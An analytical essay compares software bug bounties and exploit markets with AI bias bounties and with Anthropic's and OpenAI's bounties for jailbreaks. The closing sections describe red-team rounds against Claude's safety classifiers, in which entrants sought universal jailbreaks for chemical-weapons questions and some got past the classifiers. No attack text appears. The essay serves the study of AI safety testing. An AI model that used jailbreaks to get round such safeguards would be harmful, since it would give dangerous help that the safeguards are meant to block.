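# Bug bounties and vulnerability markets as models for AI safety and bias bounties

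## How software bug bounties and vulnerability markets work

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a product. In software, the most important flaws are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to break a program's security, for instance to read other people's data or take over their machines. Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, started a bounty in 1995. Google, Facebook and Microsoft later set up their own, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run programmes for other firms. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that HackerOne alone had passed $100 million in rewards by May 2020.

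In a second market alongside the bounties, exploit brokers buy vulnerabilities that nobody has reported to the software's maker, or working attacks on them (exploits), and resell them, often to governments.

In 2020, AI researchers proposed bounties for AI systems. Twitter ran one for bias in 2021, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid for jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give answers it was trained to refuse) and other unsafe behaviour. How much these schemes can borrow from software bounties depends on what makes software bounties work.

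### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Suppose a hunter (someone who looks for flaws under a bounty) is testing an online shop. She notices that the web address of her invoice ends in a number. She changes the number, and another customer's invoice appears.

She first checks the programme's scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts reports. Then she writes a report. GitHub, the code-hosting site, asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. The shop's security staff, or the platform on their behalf, then triage the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and has not already been reported, and judging how severe it is. Many rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10 and counts scores of 9 or above as critical. *An Empirical Study of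 Bug Bounty Programs*, by Walshe and Simpson, reports that HackerOne's standard gives firms five days to respond and ten to finish triage.

If the report is valid and new, the company pays the hunter. Anyone who reports the same flaw later gets nothing. The company's engineers then write a patch. In Sridhar and Ng's data, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. Under coordinated disclosure, the hunter keeps the flaw secret during that time and publishes after an agreed period. This is a compromise between companies, which would rather delay patches and keep flaws secret, and hunters, who used to publish without warning to force companies to act. Some programmes still forbid publication altogether, as Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) note in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*.

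### Why security needs a market

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), traced much bad security to incentives rather than poor engineering. Systems tend to fail when the people who could protect them do not bear the cost of failure. In their best-known example, American banks had to refund a disputed cash machine withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while in Britain the burden of proof lay largely on the customer. British banks grew careless, and fraud rose. Software vendors are in a similar position because they save time and money by testing less, while their customers suffer the break-ins. Techzoom (2021) went further in a white paper, arguing that users bear the entire cost of exposure to flaws and cannot measure the risk.

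The lack of measurement is also part of the problem, because buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software. Anderson had earlier compared software to the used-car market in George Akerlof's paper on "lemons". Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so sellers have no reason to offer one.

In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed that a reward could supply the missing measure of software security. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) describes the scheme in detail. The vendor offers a small reward for any new vulnerability and raises it at a steady rate until somebody claims it, then resets it to the starting amount. A tester who has found a flaw can hold out for more money, but each day of waiting raises the risk that another tester will report it first. If nobody claims the reward, the vendor can argue that breaking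 the product costs more than the sum on offer. Ozment's example uses a reward that starts at $100 and grows by $1 an hour, so it reaches $436 after fourteen days without a claim.

A figure of $436 is a weak absolute guarantee, since the data behind any popular product is worth far more. It is more useful for comparing rival products. A vendor whose own $250 reward remains unclaimed can pay an intermediary to buy one flaw in a rival's product for $100, and then advertise the difference.

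Ozment recognized that Schechter's market is an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price starts too low and rises until a seller accepts. According to auction theory, attracting bidders matters more than fine-tuning the price, and testers must spend time learning a product before they can find anything in it. Ozment therefore suggests offering high rewards at the start and putting the money in escrow, so that testers can trust the offer to last. He would also keep the number of testers secret, because testers who know one another can agree to wait for a higher price.

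Bug bounties have two weaknesses that can be reduced but not eliminated. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals, who can use it until the patch arrives. An engineer inside the company can also plant a bug for a friend outside to find.

Vendors today mostly post a price or a range for each level of severity instead of offering a reward that rises over time. Even with a rising reward, Schechter's measurement has a weakness, since a reward can go unclaimed either because the product is secure or because few competent people are looking for flaws.

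### What hunters respond to

Bug hunters decide whether and where to look for flaws by weighing the expected reward against the value of their time. Suppose a programme pays $5,000 for a certain kind of flaw, and a hunter estimates that she has a 10% chance of finding one and reporting it first. Her expected reward is 0.10 × $5,000 = $500. If the search takes 20 hours and she values her time at $50 an hour, it costs her $1,000, so it isn't worth doing. She would break even if the reward or her odds doubled, or if the search took half as long.

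*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) used public payment records from 35 HackerOne programmes to measure how a hunter's returns change as she keeps searching the same programme. Her cumulative reward grew with the number of finds k roughly as k^1.40, so later bugs paid more, but the probability of a k-th find fell as k^−1.85. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore shrank as k^−0.45, and at the tenth find it was about a third of what it was at the first. Across all programmes together, the probability fell more slowly and the expected payoff rose a little, as k^0.19. A hunter therefore does best to find the bugs her particular skills turn up and then switch to another programme. These figures don't subtract the hunter's time, on which the study had no data, so the net return from staying with one programme must be lower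 still.

The number of hunters therefore matters to the vendor. In the same data, the number of bugs rose slightly faster than the number of hunters, and each hunter contributed a limited number of bugs.

Maillart and colleagues also found that each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Sridhar and Ng doubt this because new firms may join when bounties are doing well, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. They analysed a larger dataset of more than 3,800 monthly observations from programmes that began as private, using public news of data breaches as an outside influence on firms' decisions to join. They found no statistically significant effect of new programmes. However, the estimate is imprecise, so competition between programmes remains unproven but possible.

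Their main result is that a 10% higher bounty brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports at the median, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. If a programme receiving the median four valid reports a month doubled its rewards, it could expect at most about half a report more each month. Hunters evidently work for reputation, practice and enjoyment as well as money. The elasticity estimate is probably too low, because they could not control for severity in the regression, and HackerOne's programme managers thought that the best hunters care more about price than beginners do. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has an interest in showing that cheap programmes succeed. Still, Walshe and Simpson found a similarly weak link between average bounty and number of reports in public data from 2018 and 2019.

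In those data, the average programme paid out about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. Programmes paid an average of $7,924 for a critical flaw and $225 for a low-severity one. The total works out to roughly $540 per report and is less than the cost of two extra software engineers at London salaries. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of bounties because, as Sridhar and Ng point out, it leaves out platform fees and the staff time spent sifting reports.

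### What a bounty does to the vendor

A vendor that can get bug reports cheaply might test less. Gal-Or and colleagues examined this possibility with a game-theoretic model. The vendor first chooses a release date and a bounty. Ethical and malicious hackers then race to find any severe flaw that testing missed, and only the first to find it gains anything. Longer testing makes such a flaw less likely to remain but reduces sales.

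Without a bounty, the vendor tests until another day of testing would cost as much in lost sales as it would save in expected damage. With a bounty, ethical hackers find some flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first. Each flaw that remains at release then does less damage on average, so the last days of testing save less than they cost in sales. The vendor therefore releases the product earlier, with more flaws in it.

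The 2024 version of the paper presented this as a general finding. The journal version, *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026), makes a much narrower claim, that it holds in the baseline model but can disappear when triage is congested or patches are slow. The finding is not based on data about actual release dates, so it is a plausible warning about incentives but not evidence of what vendors do.

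The model also yields a formula for the bounty. If both kinds of hacker face the same search costs, the best reward for a severe flaw is

½ (L + W − r) − C

where L is the vendor's loss from an attack, W the attacker's expected gain and r the value of reputation to an ethical hacker. C grows with the number of ethical hackers in the race and shrinks as a leftover flaw becomes more likely. A dollar's worth of public recognition thus saves the vendor fifty cents in cash. And if W is too far above r, the bounty that would win the race costs more than it is worth.

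### What brokers pay for

Brokers deal in flaws with a very high W, and they pay largely for secrecy. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) distinguishes a white market, in which vendors buy flaws to fix them, from a black market of criminals and a legal but discreet grey market. In the white market, a flaw's value drops to zero once the vendor releases a patch. Attackers still get some value from it after that, because many machines stay unpatched, but it is worth most to them while it is a zero-day, a flaw that has no patch because the vendor does not know about it.

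Aite-Novarica's *The Bug Bounty Hunter and the New Zero-Day Exploit Economy* reports that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, announced payouts of up to $3 million for flaws in Android, iOS, Windows and macOS, and said it would sell them to government agencies without telling the software's makers. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google's top reward in 2026 is $1.5 million, for an attack on the Titan M security chip in its Pixel phones that needs no click from the victim and persists on the device. The two offers come from different years and cover different targets, so they show only that a vendor's few largest rewards can be on the same scale as a broker's.

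Raising bounties further is rarely worth the money. A posted price applies to everyone, including those who would have reported for less. Suppose a programme pays $500 each for 100 reports, $50,000 in all, and doubles the price. With an elasticity of 0.2, it gets about 115 reports and pays $115,000, so each additional report costs over $4,000. The vendor also can't be sure of exclusivity, because the seller still knows the flaw after selling it. For most reports, there is no rival buyer to outbid. Over 60% of those in Walshe and Simpson's sample were of medium or low severity, and a spy agency has little use for a flaw that, for example, exposes a shop's invoices.

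Governments could in principle outbid the brokers for flaws and report them to the vendors, an idea the security analyst Dan Geer raised at the Black Hat conference in 2014. According to BizTech's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* (2015), researchers who examined the idea judged it unsustainable, mainly because so much of the zero-day trade happens in secret.

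### Does finding bugs use them up?

Buying flaws also makes sense only if the supply is limited. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that hunting for vulnerabilities might not reduce the total damage from break-ins. If flaws are very numerous and scattered at random, an attacker is unlikely to have found next the same flaw that a hunter reports. Fixing that flaw barely lowers the danger, while publishing it shows attackers how to target users who are slow to patch.

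Ozment replied in *Bug Auctions* that some flaws are easier to find than others, and that people who search with the same methods tend to find the same ones. His auction depends on this, because testers have no reason to report a flaw early unless they fear that someone else will report it first. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter then studied seven and a half years of the OpenBSD operating system. Reports of vulnerabilities in its oldest code did become rarer, but slowly. The median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years.

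*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examines a rare collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the underlying flaws, and the average exploit lasted nearly seven years. This supports Rescorla's view, at least for the deep flaws that skilled exploit developers keep. It is weaker evidence about the shallow flaws that fill most bounty queues, where duplicate reports are a common complaint. The supply of easy bugs does seem to shrink as people find them, but the supply of hard ones seems to shrink very slowly, and new code keeps adding to both.

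### The flood of AI-written reports

A bounty programme pays only for valid reports, but someone has to read all of them. Suppose a programme receives 156 valid reports a year, and checking each report, valid or not, takes an engineer two hours at $50 an hour. If one report in four is valid, checking costs $62,400 a year. If only one in twenty is valid, checking costs $312,000, more than three times what the average programme in Walshe and Simpson's study paid in rewards.

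In March 2026 Google warned of a surge of AI-generated bug reports, some about bugs that did not exist, and by early October it had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause runs to the end of the year, with an update due in early 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*.

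Reports of real bugs can overwhelm a small team as much as reports of invented ones. The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, also paused in 2026. HackerOne explained that AI had made discovery faster and wider, and that findings had exceeded the capacity to fix them (quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*).

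GitHub has kept its bounty open to the public but moved its top rewards to an invitation-only tier. From July 27, 2026, a critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme instead of the previous $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Hunters with a proven record can enter the invitation-only tier, which pays $30,000 and up. Newcomers get up to four submissions to establish themselves (GitHub, 2026). Two decades earlier, Schechter had proposed a harsher remedy, which was to charge a fee for every report.

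In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a vendor facing 100 attackers should invite only about 50 experts, because inviting more lowers each one's chance of winning and therefore their effort. Maillart and colleagues instead recommended a steady supply of newcomers, since each hunter sees only some of the bugs. GitHub's tiers give up some of that variety to shorten the queue of reports.

Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It now asks for short reports built around a reproducer, which is a file or script that triggers the bug when staff run it.

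### Five conditions for a working bounty

The software record suggests that a bounty needs five things.

1. A recognisable flaw. Hunter and vendor must be able to agree on what counts. Software has a fairly clear test, which is whether someone can read, change or run something they have no right to. Even so there are disputes at the edges. GitHub generally rejects reports in which hostile text misleads an AI tool after a user has chosen to feed it that text, on the ground that the user decided to trust it.

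2. A cheap check. A reproducer lets staff confirm a bug without following the hunter's whole chain of reasoning. Where checking takes long expert judgement, every bad report is expensive, and AI has made bad reports nearly free to write.

3. A lasting fix. A patch closes the hole for everyone who installs it, and the vendor does not pay for the same flaw twice. If small variations of a flaw keep working after the fix, the vendor is renting security by the month.

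4. An owner with reason to pay, and the means. Anderson and Moore's point applies here, since a vendor whose customers bear the damage has little cause to look for it. Good intentions are not enough either. Node.js, a widely used open-source project run by volunteers, stopped paying rewards when the Internet Bug Bounty paused, because it has no independent budget for them.

5. Legal cover for the finder. Probing someone else's system can look like a crime, so serious programmes offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. In a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne researchers that Sridhar and Ng cite, nearly a quarter had kept a vulnerability to themselves for fear of liability, because the company had no policy for receiving reports.

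## Twitter's 2021 bias bounty and the contests that followed

Two articles in 2018 suggested bounties for finding bias in algorithms. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), a group that included OpenAI staff, observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that people outside a developer had little incentive to look for bias or safety problems in its systems and no formal way to report them. Those who noticed a problem often took it to social media or the press instead. The group therefore recommended that AI developers pilot bias bounties, for showing that a system treats groups of people unfairly, and safety bounties, for showing that it can cause serious harm.

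The contests left most of the design of a bounty program open. A developer would still have to decide how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to collect and judge reports, when to publish them, how users of a finished product should report problems, and who would fix them. It would also have to avoid perverse incentives, since a badly specified bounty can draw skilled people into useless work.

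Brundage and colleagues also doubted the analogy with software. AI researchers, unlike security researchers, had no customs for handling a newly found vulnerability. There might be too few bounty hunters to give much assurance, and some problems have no ready fix. They suggested that a developer might pay for reports of such problems anyway, because accurate documentation of a weakness is useful to the people who rely on the system.

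### The model Twitter opened up

Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021 on a model that its users had already begun to test. The company had used machine learning since January 2018 to crop photos for previews. The model had learned from records of where people look in pictures. It gave each part of an image a saliency score, an estimate of how strongly that part attracts attention. The software then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point, shifting the crop if necessary to keep it inside the picture.

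In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image crop favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests, including one with 92 comparisons of lighter- and darker-skinned faces. Twitter's researchers then ran a larger study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), which found systematic differences by race and gender. DIGIT puts the bias in favour of white people at 4%.

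Cropping around a single point was part of the cause. If two faces in a photo score 0.51 and 0.49, the crop centres on the first face every time, and the second person may disappear from the preview. Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter abandon this kind of cropping. In May 2021 the company began showing photos of standard proportions uncropped in the main timeline of its mobile app.

By the time of the contest, Twitter had confirmed the main complaint, published its study and code, and partly retired the model. The contest was therefore a fairly safe experiment for the company, and entrants had to find something new.

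### One week and $7,000

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, proposed the contest for DEF CON, an annual hacker conference. Her team had about four weeks to organise it, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*. Twitter (2021) re-released the model and cropping code and accepted entries from anyone with a HackerOne account between July 30 and August 6. Each entrant had to describe a harm, explain why it mattered, supply code that reproduced it, and propose a score.

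Harms were harder to define than software security flaws. Kyra Yee, who worked on both the study and the contest, told Tech Brew that a security flaw either lets someone in or doesn't, whereas people disagree about what is harmful and what is fair. The team wrote a scoring rubric to deal with this. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes it in detail. An entry first earned points for the type of harm. Harms from ordinary pictures earned more than harms that required a doctored image. Stereotyping, denigration and under-representation earned more than psychological, economic or reputational damage.

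Four judges then applied multipliers. An entry scored higher if the harm was severe, cut across several identities or affected many users. For ordinary pictures, the judges also considered how likely the harm was, and for doctored ones, how little skill an attacker would need. Other multipliers reflected how well the entry argued that the harm mattered, how strongly it demonstrated the harm and how creative it was.

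Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at EPFL in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He used a computer-vision model to generate realistic faces with different physical features, then compared their saliency scores. The Next Web (2021) reports that the cropping model favoured faces that looked slim and young, with smooth, light or warm-coloured skin and stereotypically feminine features.

The company HALT AI won $1,000 for second place by showing that the software sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or dark skin, and people in wheelchairs. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, won $500 for third place by showing that the software was more likely to keep English text than Arabic when cropping memes. Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won $1,000 for the most innovative entry by testing emoji instead of photographs and finding that the software favored lighter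 skin tones. An anonymous participant won $1,000 for the most generalizable entry.

These findings added to what Twitter knew. Its own study had taken months and, as Yee admitted, had reduced race to Black and white. Outsiders produced evidence about age, weight, disability and writing system in one week. Such quick work gives less certainty about how large or general each effect is. Kulynych had some concerns about rigour, but thought the faster approach worthwhile if bias bounties developed as security bounties had. In that case, he wrote in a tweet quoted in Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?*, "harmful software would not sit there for years" while researchers collected rigorous proof.

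The money was a weak incentive. Twitter received about 32 entries, so the average payment per entry was roughly $219, or less than four and a half hours of work at $50 an hour. In Walshe and Simpson's data, the average payment for one critical flaw was larger than Twitter's whole prize fund. Entrants presumably took part because they found the problem interesting, wanted publicity or cared about the cause, as many software bug hunters do.

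Judging, by comparison, took a lot of work. About three-quarters of the entries arrived in the last hours, and the team had less than 48 hours to read and grade everything. Judges and staff disagreed about which entries deserved to win. They eventually created honourable mentions for important findings that had scored too low, which suggests that the rubric did not fully capture what its own makers considered a serious harm.

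In a post the following month, Twitter concluded that "we can't solve these challenges alone". Two of the organisers noted that entries came from universities, start-ups and larger firms, and that some entrants had no machine learning expertise. Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but recognised that this would need much more investment. Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty.

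### Whose harms score highest

The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that studies harm from AI, published the most thorough examination of bug bounties for algorithmic harm in January 2022. Its researchers interviewed people who run bug bounties, reviewed the literature and studied the history of vulnerability disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). They also did a case study of Twitter's contest.

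The researchers broke a bounty down into separate design choices:

- whether to accept reports only about organisations that have agreed to receive them
- whether to pay by the finding, by contract, by salary or not at all
- whether hunters may publish what they find
- whether anyone may take part
- whether the organisation or an outside platform handles the reports
- whether the programme is permanent or temporary
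- how many systems and kinds of flaw are in scope, and how much access hunters get

Twitter's contest was public, temporary and limited to one model. The company gave entrants the code and let them publish after a fixed delay without asking permission, which is more than some software bug bounty programmes allow.

They mainly criticized the extra points for harms that affect many people. Sasha Costanza-Chock, one of the researchers, told Tech Brew that small groups, especially people who face several kinds of discrimination at once, sometimes suffer the worst harms. Trans people, for example, are a small share of any large platform's users, so the scoring gave entrants a reason to study harms to larger groups instead.

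The rubric partly compensated by rewarding severity and harms that crossed several identities, and Costanza-Chock praised the attention to social context. Counting the people affected is also a reasonable way for a company to decide what to repair first, but it is a worse guide to where outsiders should search, because a company's own tests are likely to cover its largest groups best.

The Algorithmic Justice League's researchers also objected that Twitter had paid nothing to the users who raised the alarm in 2020 and had not published the winning entries' scores, so nobody could see how the rubric worked in practice. The League argued that a bounty is of little use unless the organisation has "digestive systems" for assessing reports and acting on them.

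Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a reporter for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountable algorithms, called the cropping model relatively unimportant and pointed out that the systems behind Twitter's timeline and targeted advertising remained closed. This is a fair criticism of the contest's direct benefit, but a weaker one of a first trial, because Twitter's lawyers and executives would probably have approved only a low-risk target.

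A deeper objection came from people whom bias bounties are supposed to help. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that the organisation Queer in AI held at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing. Some of the paper's co-authors had entered Twitter's contest and were disappointed that the rubric missed common harms to queer people. Yee and another of the contest's organisers were also co-authors. At the workshop, they asked nine teams, most with three to five members, to redesign the bounty.

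Six of the teams raised risks to participants. Someone who reports a harm from her own experience may have to reveal that she is queer, and searching for hateful output means reading a lot of it. Three teams thought that the need for technical knowledge would exclude many affected people. Participants also pointed out that a bounty invites suggestions for improving a system when it may be better not to use the system at all.

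Dennler and colleagues concluded that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them. Their workshop is good evidence of what a company-run contest can overlook, but it doesn't show that community ownership is necessary. No team tested a community-owned bounty, and the researchers acknowledge that the participants were conference attendees with technical training. Twitter's contest also revealed harms to disabled people and Arabic speakers, even though the company ran it entirely on its own.

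### Paying for a better model

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposed settling arguments about what counts by calculation instead. A hunter submits a rule that picks out a group of people and a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the owner's model does. The submitted model shows that improvement is possible. Without it, hunters could claim rewards for cases that are hard for any model, such as recognising a covered face.

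The owner checks the claim on test data that the hunters have not seen. If it holds up, the owner combines the models, so that the hunter's model handles the group and the old one handles everybody else. Total error then falls by

μ × Δ

where μ is the group's share of users and Δ is the fall in its error rate. Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and its error rate falls from 30% to 20%, while everyone else's stays at 10%. Total error was 0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 10% = 12%. It is now 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 10% = 11%, a fall of one percentage point.

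Groups can overlap, so a later change may undo an earlier improvement. If it does, the software reverts the earlier group to whichever past version was more accurate for it. Improving accuracy for one group therefore does not reduce it for another, apart from small statistical errors.

The scheme solves two practical problems with bounties. If the owner pays in proportion to the fall in total error, it knows the most it could owe, because error cannot fall below zero. At $1,000 per percentage point, a bounty on a model with 12% error can cost at most $12,000. Checking is also automatic, so a flood of submissions does little harm. By the paper's formula, raising the number of submissions from 1,000 to 10,000 at 95% confidence requires only about a fifth more test data.

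But small groups fare no better than they did under Twitter's rubric. A hunter who cuts the error rate from 40% to 10% for 1% of users lowers total error by only 0.3 points. She earns $300, against $1,000 in the first example, although each person in the group she helps benefits three times as much. An owner could accept smaller improvements, but it would need eight times as much test data to halve the smallest improvement it can reliably detect.

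Globus-Harris and colleagues name two kinds of bias that the scheme cannot catch. If the data contain few typical members of a group, the model may look accurate for that group but fail in use. If the data lack the information that would best predict outcomes for a group, no hunter can build a better model from them. If error stayed high after many people had tried to reduce it, the owner would at least know where to collect new data.

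Twitter's cropping model, which predicts where people look, illustrates a third gap. If people look first at young, slim faces, a model that predicted this perfectly would have no error for a bounty hunter to reduce, but the previews would still leave other people out.

The researchers tried the scheme with 83 students in 36 teams. According to Kucenko and colleagues, teams that combined their own study of the data with automated search did better than those that relied on algorithms alone. This supports involving people, at least where the only bias considered is measurable error.

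### Contests after Twitter

Later organisers kept the name and the contest format, but most of them changed the task.

| Contest | What entrants did | Time allowed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Looked for harms in Twitter's own cropping model | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Built models to label faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age group | About 6 weeks | $16,000 |
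| US Defense Department, 2024 | Looked for biased answers from an open-source language model | About 6 weeks | $24,000 |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 (three contests) | Worked on test prompts, extremist images and tree-planting sites | 6 weeks to 2 months | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

Bias Buccaneers, a nonprofit founded by the organisers of Twitter's contest, held a contest in which entrants worked with 15,000 artificial faces and earned points for accuracy and for similar accuracy across groups. It rewarded them for building a fairer tool and did not require them to expose a fault in a company's product. According to an account published by OECD OPSI, the group hoped to hold at least two more bounties in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no further contests and no published results from the first.

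The Defense Department's contest was closer to a bug bounty. Members of the public in the United States questioned a language model through a chat window, with no need to write code, and looked for discrimination relevant to the department's work. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first prize. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" The department had announced the contest as the first of two.

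Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Chowdhury, announced ten contests with support from Google.org. The first reused data from a 2023 DEF CON contest. Beginners looked for gaps in the data and wrote prompts that would produce harmful answers, while advanced entrants built a model to predict which prompts would succeed. Later contests moved further from bias, to detecting extremist propaganda and helping the Indian Forest Service choose where to plant trees. Separate levels, including one for a written position paper, made entry easier for people who don't code, but the winners still came mainly from engineering, data science and similar fields.

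### Why other companies stayed away

Kucenko and colleagues, whose search ended in November 2024, found one more programme, a Bugcrowd service that privately recruits testers for clients. Twitter was the only company they found that had run a bias bounty on its own AI system, although the research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. Some of Bugcrowd's clients may have run one without announcing it.

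The explanations in the survey are mostly commentators' informed guesses about what companies think. Staff time is a more plausible obstacle than prize money. The largest prize fund was only $24,000, but Twitter needed its ethics team and four judges to grade 32 entries, and a permanent programme could attract far more. Bad publicity is another possible obstacle. NBC News reported Twitter's results under a headline that began "Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamophobic", which other executives may have taken as a warning.

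Twitter also risked less than most companies would, because its cropping code was already public and it was already phasing the model out. A bank that opened its lending model would reveal something valuable, and a serious finding might force it to rebuild or withdraw a system it depended on.

Companies have legal reasons both to look for bias and to avoid looking. Peter Cassat, a lawyer quoted by Built In, said that any method of reducing discrimination also reduces the risk of legal claims. A team at the Queer in AI workshop thought that legal risk discouraged companies from uncovering harms. Both can be right, because looking for bias makes a company safer if it can fix what it finds, but otherwise leaves written evidence that it knew about the problem.

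Kayser-Bril's explanation seems the strongest. The people whom a biased system harms are often not its owner's paying customers, and regulators rarely hold the owner accountable for the damage. Anderson and Moore described a milder form of this problem in computer security. A software vendor's customers may leave after a break-in, but a rejected job applicant was never a customer of the firm that sold the screening software and may never learn that the software was biased.

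## Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks and unsafe behaviour

Most companies have avoided bias bounties, but some developers of advanced language models pay outsiders to find other safety flaws. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may release a more capable model only if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Jailbreaks get past those safeguards, so Anthropic needs to know how hard they are to find.

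### Why Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks

By August 2024, Anthropic had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. That month, its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a narrower one, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. The questions would come from high-risk fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

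A jailbreak that works on one question is of little use to an attacker if the harm depends on many steps, as making a weapon does. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker can get help with every step without finding a new method each time. Narrow jailbreaks are also more common, and Anthropic expects people to keep finding them, so a bounty on each could mean paying indefinitely for small variations. A fixed list of questions also settles most of what counts as success in advance, which Twitter's judges had struggled to do.

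A narrow jailbreak may still expose something dangerous, but a bounty hunter who finds one has no financial reason to report it.

### A round with no winner and a round with four

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first two rounds. Both tested Claude together with classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and Claude's answers. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas.

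In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic had not yet shown that a practical product could resist attacks equally well.

Anthropic then built a version of its classifiers that needed less compute and made Claude refuse only slightly more harmless requests than it did without them. From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to get past the classifiers by getting Claude to give detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the test. All of them passed the first question. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that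 one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

Anthropic had offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight levels by any means. It added prizes for the other two finishers and paid $55,000 in total. That averages roughly $15 an hour across all participants, though nearly all of them earned nothing. At $50 an hour, their time would have cost $185,000.

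The two results are less different than they look. Suppose that hunters find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then

e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 44%

The first system could therefore have been just as easy to break and still have gone unbroken in its round. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and a skilled hunter gets more done in an hour than a beginner. But it shows that a single unclaimed reward proves little about how hard a system is to break. Schechter's reward for software flaws had the same weakness.

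### How the grader judged success

Claude graded the answers obtained in the public test, so participants did not have to wait for staff to read them. It compared each answer with one from an internal model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail for the answer to count as harmful.

Comparing answers with the unguarded model's made checking easier, but it measured how much of that model's answer came through, not whether the instructions would work, so an entrant could pass even if both models made the same mistake. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic found that running it again would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. Staff still had to decide whether a method was universal, because some entrants had adapted theirs heavily between questions.

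The test was easier than real misuse in two ways. The grader told entrants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and close gaps as it found them. But a real attacker could continue for more than seven days, and may have far more at stake than a $20,000 prize.

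Rewards rose in later rounds. In May 2025, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 to break unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the researchers to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a top reward of $35,000 for a more recent round.

### What testers found in Claude Fable 5

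Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Before the release, Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan ran a public bounty and a private one, in which entrants had to get a model to complete realistic attack tasks. The public bounty used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards.

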